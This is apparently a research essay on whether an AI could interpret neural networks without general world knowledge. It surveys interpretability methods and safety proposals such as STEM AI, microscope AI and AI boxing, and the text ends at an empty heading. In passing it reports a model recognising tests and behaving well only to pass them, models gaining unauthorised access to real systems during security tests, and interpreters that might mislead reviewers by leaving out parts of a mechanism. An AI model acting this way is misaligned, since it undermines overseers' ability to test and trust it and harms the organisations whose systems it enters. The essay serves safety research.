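# Can an AI interpret neural networks without general world knowledge?

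## What interpretation involves and what ignorance would mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program does its task well. Developers design the training but almost never understand the mechanism it produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out that mechanism. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a practical standard for success: people understand a network's mechanism when they can use their knowledge of it to predict the network's behaviour, even on new inputs, or to reach some other practical goal, such as controlling the network better. Human researchers still do much of this work, but language models have begun to do some of it, which raises the question of how much general world knowledge such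 a model needs.

Some researchers would like to build an AI that can explain how a neural network works but knows very little about the world, mainly because such an AI would have fewer ways to do harm. Given the several billion numbers inside a company's customer-service chatbot, it might report that one part detects a repeated name, another copies the name forward, and a third blocks the copy under certain conditions. It would not know what a refund is, how to get past a login page, or who is running it and why. Whether anyone could build it depends on what interpretation requires. Below, "interpreter" means whatever tries to explain a network (a person, a program or a model), and "target network" means the network it tries to explain.

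### A network small enough to read

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network that reads a string of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the string c, x, a, it gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. A simplified version with hand-picked numbers shows how the network can compute these fractions.

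The network receives the letter a as (1, 0, 0), c as (0, 1, 0) and x as (0, 0, 1). Its first part multiplies the three numbers by 0, 0 and 1 and adds the results, which gives 1 for x and 0 for anything else. Its second part averages the first part's outputs up to the current position.

| Position | Letter | First part gives | Second part gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | x | 1 | (0 + 1) / 2 = 1/2 |
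| 3 | a | 0 | (0 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 1/3 |

The multipliers 0, 0 and 1 are weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every input string. The numbers in the last two columns are activations, which the network computes for each input. The first part's output is a feature because it responds to one recognisable thing, the presence of an x. The two parts, one flagging and the other averaging, together form a circuit.

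In larger networks, a feature can be spread across several units. Suppose an x raises one unit by 0.6 and another by 0.8. Then 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second equals 1 whenever an x appears. Researchers call such a fixed combination a direction, and many of the features they look for are directions.

### The steps of the work

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps that apply to engines as well as networks: break the thing into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test the hypotheses. To work out what an interpreter must know, we need to split the second step into stating what a part computes and stating what its numbers stand for, because these can draw on quite different knowledge.

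Splitting the toy network is trivial, but real networks are harder to split because a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. The most popular remedy in recent years, sparse dictionary learning, trains a second, small network to rewrite the target's activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large list of directions, in the hope that each entry matches one feature. The rewriting loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes that networks need untangling at all. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately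 and estimates that roughly 90% of those in one open language model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. The estimate is preliminary and depends on the threshold for what counts as one job.

Whoever is right, splitting is mostly mathematics, but it requires running text through the target, and the choice of text matters. Sharkey and colleagues report that dictionaries trained on general text usually have no good entry for "refusing a harmful request", while dictionaries trained on chat transcripts do. So somebody has to know that the target is a chatbot, or at least give the interpreter chat transcripts.

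The next step is to describe what each part does. For the toy network, the description might be "the first part gives 1 for the third symbol and 0 for the others; the second takes a running average". This description doesn't depend on facts about the world, but such descriptions can depend on a lot of mathematics. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap round, as hours do on a clock, by using a Fourier transform (a way of breaking a signal into waves). Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect.

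An interpreter without world knowledge runs into trouble when it has to say what a part represents. One of Khan and colleagues' networks is a spam detector, which answers "not spam", "spam", "spam" to the words "Hi", "offer", "free". Its key part does much the same job as the x-flagger, with a longer list of symbols. An interpreter with no knowledge of the world could produce that list correctly and completely, but it would need some acquaintance with junk mail to call it a list of spam keywords. In this case, the target's own outputs supply the word "spam", which is a large hint. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, for other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Its activations might well look like a jumble to an interpreter that had never heard of the ship.

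An interpreter with world knowledge can still get the mechanism wrong. The spam part checks each word by itself, but one of the AI agents that Khan and colleagues tested proposed that it combined signals from earlier words.

The last step is therefore to test the description. On the string c, x, a, "the first part flags x" and "the first part flags the second position" fit equally well, but running the network on x, c, a shows which is wrong. A stronger test keeps c, x, a as the input and changes an activation, overwriting the first part's first output with a 1. If the description is right, the network should now behave as though it had read x, x, a and give 1, 1, 2/3, which it does. This shows that the rest of the network uses the activation as a flag for x, which observation alone cannot show. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, recommends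 using predictions of this sort to check understanding of large models too. For example, if a single direction in a chatbot's activations controls whether it refuses requests, deleting that direction should make the chatbot comply.

Testing requires experimental judgment and working code, which current AI interpreters tend to lack. Khan and colleagues had four language models follow the same routine of observing part of a network, forming a hypothesis and intervening, and had people grade the test plans from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 wrote the highest-rated plans, averaging 1.71, but only 52% of its attempts to run code worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran code successfully 93% of the time but scored 1.24 for its plans. Neither weakness is a lack of facts about the world, which is mildly encouraging for building an interpreter without world knowledge. But the networks in the study perform small algorithmic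 tasks such as counting, sorting and matching, so world knowledge had little chance to matter.

Nobody can yet complete all these steps for a whole large model. A year ago, Google DeepMind's team still felt that near-complete reverse engineering was "far out of reach". In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reported that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output reveals less.

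### Three kinds of ignorance

"Knows little" could mean several things. The proposal is for an interpreter to do without world knowledge, meaning facts about people, places, events, technology and culture. It would plainly still need formal knowledge of mathematics, algorithms and logic, which would be the same if history had gone differently.

Formal knowledge and world knowledge are hard to separate cleanly, and programming involves both. Knowing how to sort a list is formal knowledge, but knowing which arguments a particular software library expects is knowledge of something that particular people made. Khan and colleagues' agents often failed because they misused the library through which they inspected the target. However, they could open and read the files of a helper library during the task, so an interpreter can look up some of the facts it needs instead of already knowing them. The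 relevant kind of knowledge here is therefore parametric knowledge, meaning what a model knows from its weights without being told in the prompt.

Ignorance of software exploits is narrower. The interpreter would not know how to find flaws in programs and use them to break in, but it could still know all of European history. This ignorance is difficult to achieve because the interpreter constantly has to write code.

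An AI interpreter could also be ignorant of its own situation. A model has situational awareness when it knows that it is a model and knows how people train, test and use it. Google DeepMind's post gives an example of why this matters. Anthropic ran its existing tests for misbehaviour on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. An interpreter needs to know about neural networks to do its work, so this kind of ignorance would mean that it never applies that knowledge to itself.

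A model can be skilled at exploiting software without an accurate picture of its own situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake meant the connection was live. The break-ins succeeded despite this incorrect description, though what the models inferred from the evidence they saw is a separate question. Removing a model's situational awareness would therefore not, by itself, remove its ability to attack software.

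### A test for separation

To check a claim that an interpreter is both skilled and ignorant, we can compare two interpreters with the same size, design and training in interpretation, one of which lacks a particular body of knowledge. We would test both on that knowledge and on interpretation.

The first step is to confirm that the supposedly ignorant model lacks the knowledge. Its score on the knowledge test should fall to that of a model never trained on the material. That score will usually be above zero, since random guessing gets 25% on questions with four options. A score far below 25% would suggest that the model still has the knowledge, because it has to recognise the right answers to avoid them so reliably.

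Then compare the two on interpretation. Separation is full if the ignorant interpreter does as well as its twin, within the error of measurement. There is none if it does no better than guesswork. Anything in between is partial, and a simple fraction expresses how much of the skill survives:

(ignorant twin's score − guessing score) / (ordinary twin's score − guessing score)

The benchmark of Khan and colleagues contains 84 circuits with 163 labelled parts, built from short programs so that the right answers are known. The interpreter must assign each part one of five roles. For example, the part that flags x is an "indicator" and the part that averages is an "aggregator". The most common role, "mapper", applies to 72 of the 163 parts, so an interpreter that always answered "mapper" would score 44%. The best model scored 79%. If a version of that model without general world knowledge also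 scored 79%, the skill this test measures would be fully separable from that knowledge. A score of 44% would mean no separation, and 62% would mean that about half the skill had survived.

A single average can hide differences between the steps of interpretation. An interpreter might describe circuits as well as ever but be very bad at naming what they represent. That is also partial separation, and it is good enough for some uses. It makes sense to score the steps separately and to repeat the whole comparison for each kind of ignorance.

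An interpreter's memory can distort the result. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1 about a well-known circuit in the small language model GPT-2, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Claude recited the circuit's parts and their exact locations from memory, without running any experiments. Removing such knowledge could lower an interpreter's score on that circuit without reducing its skill, which would make separation look worse than it was. Khan and colleagues left the circuit out of their benchmark for this reason. Haklay and colleagues also tested whether the interpreter relied on memory by mixing increasing proportions of shuffled results into the experimental results it saw. If it did, its accuracy should barely change. Accuracy held up until the shuffled share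 passed about 70% and then fell sharply, so the interpreter was using the evidence, although memory may have helped to keep the score up before that point.

Informed guessing is harder to deal with. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude could also guess roughly the right algorithm for a circuit whose published analysis it showed no sign of remembering. When Khan and colleagues had the coding agent Claude Code work on 31 of their tasks without a fixed routine, it worked out 4 of them from the example inputs and outputs, without loading the network. An ignorant interpreter would probably guess less well because it would know less about the tasks people tend to set. That would partly be a loss of interpretive skill, since good guesses lead to good hypotheses. But a guess isn't an interpretation until it has been tested against the network's internals, and a fair comparison would credit only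 explanations that have survived an intervention.

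## Proposals to keep an AI ignorant, and the objections

Before language models could do much interpretation, researchers were already proposing AI systems with deliberate gaps in their knowledge. They usually wanted to keep an AI from learning about humans, since an AI that understands people is better able to deceive them. The proposed systems were meant for other work, such as protein folding or city planning, so not all of the arguments apply to an AI that interprets neural networks.

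### The case for ignorance about humans

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urge caution about AI that models humans, meaning AI that has learned what people want, approve of or are likely to do. Their first worry is that such an AI's work is harder to check. In their example, an AI designs a city's transit system and people review the design before anyone builds it. The reviewers may approve a bad design because it looks good to them. An AI that knows nothing about the reviewers can't aim for that, so their approval is better evidence that the design is good.

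An interpreter raises the same problem, because people have to judge its explanations. Suppose, as an invented example, that it writes 100 explanations, half of them right, and reviewers accept all 50 of the right ones. If it knows nothing about reviewers, perhaps 10 of the wrong ones look convincing by accident, so 50 of the 60 accepted explanations (83%) are right. If it has learned what persuades reviewers, perhaps 40 of the wrong ones look convincing, and only 50 of the 90 accepted explanations (56%) are right. Two equally accurate interpreters can therefore deserve very different amounts of trust.

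Even if an AI is ignorant, its developers can still select for results that look good, whether or not they are correct. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that this happens when developers keep fixing a system until its results look good, but they expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside an AI that models its reviewers. Interpretation has some extra protection, because intervening on the target network can show that an explanation is wrong, however convincing it looks.

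Their second worry is bugs. If a sign error made an AI pursue the opposite of its objective, the result would probably be less terrible for an objective about abstract puzzles than for one about human preferences. A good model of human psychology would also make it easier for a faulty AI to manipulate people, hide what it is doing or find gaps in their security. Two further worries are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and an AI that predicts goal-seeking beings might develop goal-seeking parts of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think this last effect is small.

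They concede that avoiding human models is difficult. It is hard to tell an AI what you want if it doesn't know what people usually mean, and even a set of puzzles reveals something about the people who wrote it. They also think designers should decide early whether to model humans, because it should be done very well or not at all. This is a problem for an interpreter that is only partly ignorant, because it might know enough about reviewers to mislead them but too little to see what they need from an explanation.

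### The cost to supervision

People can train an AI on its results alone, or they can also reward good methods. Feedback on methods matters for safety because an AI can reach the right answer in a bad way. But people's judgements about methods reflect human habits and preferences, which the AI will pick up. Keeping the AI ignorant of humans therefore means giving up much of the feedback that would help keep it honest.

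Feedback on an AI's methods can teach it about people, but how much it adds depends on the AI's task. An AI for marketing has to learn about people anyway, so the feedback reveals little extra. For an AI that does physics, the feedback could be the main source of information about people.

Interpretation resembles physics in that predictions can be tested by experiment, at least when the target network does something mathematical. Developers could train the interpreter to predict the results of interventions, and a program could score its predictions by running the target network, without any human judgement. But this training would reward any method that predicts well, including methods nobody can follow. Teaching the interpreter to explain itself clearly would bring human preferences back into the training.

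Keeping an interpreter ignorant of people might make one part of supervising it easier. Supervisors with tools for looking inside an AI may be able to tell whether it is thinking about people at all long before they can distinguish helpful thoughts about people from manipulative ones. Any sign that the interpreter had a model of its reviewers would be a warning, though the same sign would be normal in an ordinary language model.

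### STEM AI and microscope AI

Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes two relevant designs. The first, STEM AI, learns only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and its developers use interpretability tools to check that it isn't thinking about anything else. Hubinger sees its narrowness as perhaps its biggest drawback, but notes that problems such as protein folding might be valuable enough to justify it. Whether narrow systems would be enough depends on whether truly general ones are feasible and economically necessary. Hubinger refers readers to Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) on that question.

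Hubinger also says that STEM AI "can't be used to do alignment work". Its safety comes from never thinking about humans, and aligning an AI with humans requires thinking about them. This would rule out an ignorant interpreter if all interpretation counted as alignment work in this sense, but some clearly doesn't. An AI can discover that a network computes a running average without thinking about anyone's values. A chatbot's weights, however, hold a great deal of information about people, so a STEM AI that studied them closely would be thinking about things it was never supposed to consider. Hubinger worries that a STEM AI might build other models that consider such things. The same problem would arise with an interpreter even if it built nothing, because its developers would give it such a model to study.

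Using STEM AI for interpretability is also somewhat circular. No one can trust a STEM AI without good interpretability tools, so it can't supply the first ones. People, or AI systems with ordinary knowledge, would have to check the first ignorant interpreter.

The second design, microscope AI, comes from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah and is described in Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Developers train a model to predict a dataset, look inside it to see what it has learned, and use what they find to make their own decisions. The model never acts. In Olah's example, linguists would get access to all the knowledge of language inside Google Translate instead of asking it for translations.

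In this design the target network can know any amount about the world, because it is meant to be safe by not acting. But someone still has to interpret the network, and an AI that did so would be reading the knowledge that an ignorant interpreter is meant to lack. Olah has written that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". If that is right, no interpreter could fully understand a model of human writing and stay ignorant of humans. The principle is convincing for what a model's features represent, but less so for its mechanisms. For example, an interpreter could trace how a chatbot copies a repeated name without learning anything about the person.

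Hubinger doubts that prediction can be cleanly separated from planning, which is a problem for Microscope AI. A model that can identify the best action for someone in a given situation probably has to search through possible actions, which is already a kind of planning. A model that only stores knowledge may therefore be hard to build, or at least hard to recognise. The same difficulty applies to an interpreter, which may have to work out good chess moves to predict what a chess network will do.

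Hubinger reports that Olah also thinks microscopes are unlikely to compete with AI agents, and is more hopeful about using interpretability to audit models before release. Hubinger is a little more hopeful about microscopes where people make a small number of important decisions, such as in running a company, because keeping a human in the loop is then only a small disadvantage. Competition is less of a threat to an ignorant interpreter, because a company could keep selling its agents and use the interpreter to inspect them. The interpreter would have to compete only with other inspection methods.

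### Davidad's test

"Abstract problems" is a vague description of what an AI may safely learn from. The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as Davidad, proposes a stricter standard. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* quotes and defends it ("boxing" means sealing an AI off from the world). Under this standard, developers should admit only training data that would be just as likely in a very different universe as in ours. In Davidad's imagined universe, octopus-like minds made of silicon compounds built AI, and atoms follow the Bohr model, an early and simplified picture of the atom. Davidad's model case of acceptable data is games of Go that a program plays against itself.

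Bayes' rule shows why equal likelihood is the right condition. An AI's odds that it is in our universe and not the octopuses', after it has seen some data, are:

odds before × (probability of the data here / probability of the data there)

If the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the data don't change the odds. If the training problems use base 10, and the probability of that is 90% here but 10% among the octopuses, because they might prefer to count in eights, the fraction is 9. One clue like this reveals very little, but the fractions for independent clues multiply, so ten clues that each double the odds would raise them by a factor of 1,024.

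Davidad adds the condition that the AI should have no clock, network connection or source of randomness, so that its training becomes a fixed mathematical calculation. The calculation gives the same result wherever it runs, so the result can't contain information about the surroundings. Facts can enter only through the data. Rare hardware errors can change the result, but they are random and so carry no useful information.

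*I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* claims that these measures need not reduce performance. It cites Davidad's view that developers could make large-scale training deterministic with no noticeable penalty. This addresses the computer but not the training data, and restricting the data is what would really reduce performance.

Even designing a faster computer chip, for example, requires knowing what existing factories can make, which materials and tools are on sale, how current compilers work and what people want from a chip. All of that depends on our history, and the chemistry involved depends on our atoms. Only a few narrow parts of the job, such as arranging components to shorten the wires between them, would look the same to the octopuses. An AI that had learned only from those parts would be much less useful than one that could do the whole job.

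Interpretation does better than chip design on this test, provided that the target network passes it too:

| Target network | Does it pass? | What its weights could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Adds randomly generated numbers | Very nearly | How its makers write numbers |
| Plays Go, having learned only against itself | Very nearly | The rules of one board game |
| Predicts how proteins fold | No | Chemistry and biology |
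| Detects spam | No | Some vocabulary, and what people try to sell |
| Answers customers' questions | No | Language, products, people and much else |

No real network passes perfectly, since even the way a computer rounds numbers reflects its designers' choices. But counting and sorting networks like those in Khan and colleagues' study come close. The octopuses would presumably want to add too, and their networks might well learn the same methods as ours. Developers could also generate such tasks at random and train as many networks on them as they liked, so an interpreter could get a lot of practice without learning much about us.

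A language model trained on human text is an unsuitable target for an interpreter meant to stay ignorant of the world, however carefully the interpreter itself is trained. The model's weights carry information about humans, since text written by octopuses would have produced different weights. Developers could finish training the interpreter before showing it a chatbot, but the interpreter could then learn facts about the world from the chatbot as it worked.

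The test is stricter than many purposes require. The protein network fails because it reveals chemistry, but it contains little that would help an AI manipulate a reviewer. Someone who shared Kumar and Garrabrant's worries might be willing to let an interpreter study it, though someone worried about biological weapons would not.

### Too weak to help, or too strong to be safe

Even if developers built an ignorant interpreter, it might be too weak a tool to make much difference. A tool saves researchers only the time they would have spent on the steps it takes over. In theoretical alignment research, coding an experiment may take hours or days, while working out which experiment is worth running takes weeks or months. If the thinking takes 20 working days and the coding takes 2, a tool that coded instantly would cut the total from 22 days to 20, making the work only 10% faster.

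An interpreter without world knowledge would leave people to choose which of a chatbot's behaviours to investigate and to say what its features represent, and those could easily be the slow steps. But people can't read through billions of weights, so an interpreter that found the few hundred that mattered would make some investigations possible for the first time. It would save people a lot of work in finding out whether a refusal depends on a single direction, but little in deciding whether a model's idea of fairness is a good one.

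In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares criticise plans to have AI solve the alignment problem. They think the problem requires a far better understanding of intelligence, and that scientists have made only a little progress towards one in seventy years. They argue that any AI able to supply that understanding would be "smart enough to be dangerous, strategic, and deceptive", and that people couldn't tell its correct solutions from its mistakes or traps.

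This claim is about solving alignment and doesn't automatically extend to interpretation. Explaining one circuit takes far less ability, and current language models already do some interpretation even though nobody has solved alignment. But interpretation is one way to get the understanding of intelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Explaining everything a frontier model does might require an AI about as capable as the one they fear. Nobody knows how much an interpreter could explain before it became that capable.

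Their argument about checking is also weaker for interpretation. People may have no safe way to try out a method for aligning an AI much smarter than they are, but they can test an explanation of a circuit the same day. These tests cover only the predictions that someone thinks to check, however, and a deceptive interpreter could describe most of a mechanism accurately and leave out one part.

To mislead people, an interpreter would have to know what to leave out of its explanations, and keeping it ignorant could make that harder. A Go program can be far stronger than any human player and still be no threat, because it knows only about Go. An interpreter that had studied only arithmetic networks might be safe for the same reason, however good it became. The comparison fails for an interpreter that studies a chatbot able to persuade, plan and lie, because explaining how the chatbot does these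 things would require working out how they are done.

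## Recovering algorithms from weights alone

Several methods can already work out something about how a network operates using mathematics alone. They are the best evidence that interpretation can be separated from world knowledge. But they have only been used on networks far simpler than a chatbot, so it is hard to tell how much of their success is due to the methods and how much to the networks being easy to interpret.

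### Putting a shuffled network back together

*I dropped a neural net* is a puzzle in which the trading firm Jane Street took apart a trained network and challenged people to reassemble it. The network has 48 blocks. In each block, an input layer turns 48 numbers into 96, and the block replaces any negative ones with zero. An output layer then turns the 96 back into 48, which the block adds to the numbers it received. A final layer produces a single prediction.

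Solvers received the 97 layers in random order, the source code for a block and for the final layer, and 10,000 rows of data. Each row held 48 inputs, the network's prediction and the true value. The inputs had names like "measurement_0", and the only clue to their meaning was the puzzle's description of the network as a trading model.

A solver must pair each input layer with its output layer and then put the 48 blocks in order. There are about 10<sup>122</sup> possible arrangements, far too many to try. Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, found the pairs from the weights. Multiplying an output layer's weights by an input layer's gives a 48-by-48 grid of numbers. If the layers belong together, the numbers on the grid's diagonal tend to be negative, because training tends to keep signals at a stable size and each block does its part by cancelling a little of what it receives. Layers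 from different blocks give a grid with no such pattern. Park scored every possible pair with the formula:

|sum of the diagonal| / √(sum of the squares of all the entries)

The true pairs scored between 1.76 and 3.28, and no false pair scored above 0.58.

A less reliable score can also work. *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* (2026) describes one that ranked the true partner first for only 4 of the 48 input layers. The Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total score, still recovered all 48 pairs. Suppose input layer A scores 5 with output layer X and 4 with Y, while B scores 4.5 with X and 1 with Y. Both score highest with X, but matching A with Y and B with X gives a total of 8.5, compared with 6 for the other matching.

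Ordering the blocks required the data. Park sorted them by the size of their output weights, then swapped neighbouring blocks whenever a swap brought the network's predictions closer to the recorded ones. After 72 swaps, the predictions matched. Park also tried and failed to find out what the data described, and suspected it might be synthetic.

Park therefore reassembled the network perfectly without knowing what any of its inputs meant. This is good evidence that working out how a network's parts fit together doesn't require world knowledge, but reassembling the network doesn't explain its predictions. The solvers also knew more than their finished methods require. Park noticed the diagonal pattern by training a similar network on the same data, and the *Humpty Dumpty* post made heavy use of Claude Code, whose model has a great deal of world knowledge. An interpreter without world knowledge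 could run either method, but might find it harder to invent one.

### From programs to weights and back

An interpreter needs a suitable language to write down a network's algorithm. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers compute. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. They process a sequence of tokens, such as words or letters, by alternating between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the sequence, and MLP layers do calculations at each position separately.

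RASP has instructions for both. An "elementwise" operation does the same calculation at every position. "Select" chooses which positions each position should read from, and "aggregate" averages the values at those positions. The x-counting network described earlier is a short RASP program. An elementwise operation flags each x, select chooses each position and everything before it, and aggregate takes the average.

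Sorting takes a little more work. For each number in the list 30, 10, 20, a program can select the smaller numbers and count them, which gives 2, 0, 1. These counts are the numbers' positions in the sorted list, starting from 0, so a second select and aggregate can move each number into place.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. Tracr first makes a graph of the program's operations and lists the values each variable could take. It then translates elementwise operations into MLPs and select-aggregate pairs into attention, assigns these blocks to layers in a workable order, connects them, and writes out the weights. Each variable gets its own part of the activations, whereas features in trained networks are rarely separated so cleanly. In the compiled x-counter, the activations at each position consist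 of 14 numbers, of which 12 describe the input, one flags an x, and one holds the running fraction.

Because Tracr can produce any number of networks whose algorithms are known, researchers can use it to train an AI to recover algorithms from weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, wrote a generator of random RASP programs. It starts with a pool of two variables, the tokens and their positions. It repeatedly applies one of five RASP functions to variables from the pool and adds the result to the pool. Later it starts removing variables once it has used them, until only the program's output is left. After discarding programs that were too long, compiled too slowly or broke Tracr's rules, Thurnherr and Riesen had about 533,000 pairs of programs and weights. The programs had 5 to 12 lines, and the networks had 8 to 42 weight matrices (grids of weights).

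The decompiler is itself a transformer, adapted from OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper. It receives each weight matrix as a list of numbers, with a label for the matrix's shape, location and role. It then writes a program one piece at a time, choosing a function and up to three inputs for each line.

Thurnherr and Riesen tested it on 1,000 new programs. It reproduced 26% of them exactly, and 73% of its programs behaved the same as the originals. The second figure matters more because different programs can do the same job. In one case, the two programs differed only in that one took the absolute value of a number and the other replaced negative numbers with 0. The number was a count, so it was never negative and both programs gave the same result.

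This decompiler is probably the closest yet to the interpreter without world knowledge that some researchers want. It learned only from random programs and their weights, so its training data would very nearly pass Davidad's test. The main trace of human habits in that data is that the program generator uses each function about as often as people do in handwritten programs.

However, the test was fairly easy. About 60% of the programs in a sample behaved identically to at least one other program in the dataset, so the decompiler had probably seen many of the test functions before. Compiled weights are also mostly zeros in a regular pattern, while trained weights are dense, with no obvious pattern, so a decompiler that works on compiled weights may not work on trained ones. The decompiler is also about 1,000 times larger than the networks it decompiles, and at that ratio a model with a billion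 weights would need a decompiler with a trillion.

### Algorithms that nobody wrote

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, avoided the first of these problems by working directly on trained transformers. Their method starts by using algebra to rewrite the whole network as a program in a version of RASP, and it doesn't involve training a decompiler.

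Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total, so the final activations are a sum of contributions that arrived by different routes through the layers. Huang and colleagues' method converts the network into a program with a separate variable for each route. The program does the same thing as the network if layer normalisation, a rescaling step, can be replaced by a fixed calculation. But the number of routes grows exponentially with depth. On the task of finding the most common character in a string, a one-layer network became a 56-line program, and a four-layer network became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

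The method then simplifies the program by replacing parts of it with constants and keeping the changes that barely affect the output. Where it can, it replaces the remaining tables of numbers with standard operations from a library, such as "find the matching token" or "look one position back". Huang and colleagues count a result as a success if the short program gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. Both programs for the most common character shrank to three lines, which average the tokens to get each one's frequency and output the most frequent.

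The recovered algorithm can differ from the one a person would write. Huang and colleagues' sorting network outputs one number at a time, at each step finding the smallest number larger than the last, whereas the hand-written RASP program counts smaller numbers. One line of the recovered program matched nothing in the library, so people had to work out what it did from examples, which took mathematical judgement but no knowledge of the world.

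Huang and colleagues tried 28 tasks and recovered programs for 17:

| Type of task | Tasks | Network also worked on longer inputs | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 17 | 14 | 9 |

Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. All 17 programs came from networks that still worked on the longer inputs, which suggests that those networks had learned a general rule. For each task, they trained many networks and chose the one that did best on long inputs, so they selected the networks most likely to contain a short program.

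High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a short program exists. Six networks were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but did badly on longer ones. Huang and colleagues looked for programs that matched these networks on just the short inputs, and found them for three of the six.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, an automatic method that makes its target networks even simpler. It works on recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and carry a set of numbers forward as memory. For each task, MIPS searches for the smallest network that does it perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing the network's behaviour, and looks for whole numbers or bits encoded in the memory.

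Suppose one of the memory numbers only takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS can then treat the memory as holding those whole numbers. It makes a table of how they change with each input and searches for a short formula that fits the table.

In a network that adds binary numbers, MIPS found four clusters of memory states, which two bits can represent. One bit is the current digit of the answer and the other is the carry. The program MIPS generated sets the carry to 1 when at least two of three digits (the old carry and the two incoming digits) are 1, which is the rule people use to add binary numbers by hand. MIPS generated it without using examples of human code. The program labels the bits "a" and "b", so a reader has to recognise which one is the carry.

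MIPS wrote correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most capable models, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 that it did not. The comparison was uneven because GPT-4 Turbo was given only two short lists for each task, while MIPS had a fully trained network. The result is also weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a method with no world knowledge could solve problems that a model with a lot of it did not.

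The failures suggest that MIPS depends heavily on simple targets. It recovered addition in base 2 but failed in bases 3 to 7, although the method of carrying is essentially the same. It also failed when networks stored information as continuous quantities, as they did to find the most frequent number in a list. In other cases, the formula search failed because of a few wrong entries in the table, though Michaud and colleagues note that a person could still work out the formula by looking. They had already discarded every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, and 16 of the remaining 62 required storing only one number in memory.

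### What would have to scale

The number of weights is only part of the difficulty. Some of Huang and colleagues' larger networks, which have around three million weights, reduce to programs of a few lines. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, also trained on algorithmic tasks and offered as difficult tests. ARC says the field is not close to fully understanding them. Its standard is stricter than Huang and colleagues', whose programs may disagree with the network on up to 10% of inputs. That tolerance is fine for learning how a network usually sorts numbers, but a program within it could still miss a rare and dangerous behaviour.

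Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could describe a whole language model, because the training data are so varied and include both grammar and world knowledge. One rule can sort any list, but no rule generates the capitals of the world's countries, so the shortest program for that part of a model is more or less a list of them. An interpreter without world knowledge might explain how the model looks up an entry, but the list itself would be world knowledge.

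A language model may still contain smaller programs worth recovering. One program extracted by Huang and colleagues copies a string by finding the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and repeating the token that followed it. Researchers have found the same mechanism, known as an induction head, in real language models, but nobody has yet shown that Huang's method can extract such a program from them.

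An interpreter may also be able to reuse what it has learned from small networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying the algorithm. The method is to make several variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task, then compare the activations. If a network resembles the other network's variants about as closely as it resembles its own, the two probably use the same algorithm.

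Sun and Toneva tried this on language models completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The score (from 0 to 1) averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of models, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families. An interpreter without world knowledge could use such a test to recognise a known mechanism in a larger model, but someone would first have to locate the relevant circuit and explain the mechanism in the smaller one.

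### Predicting behaviour without explaining it

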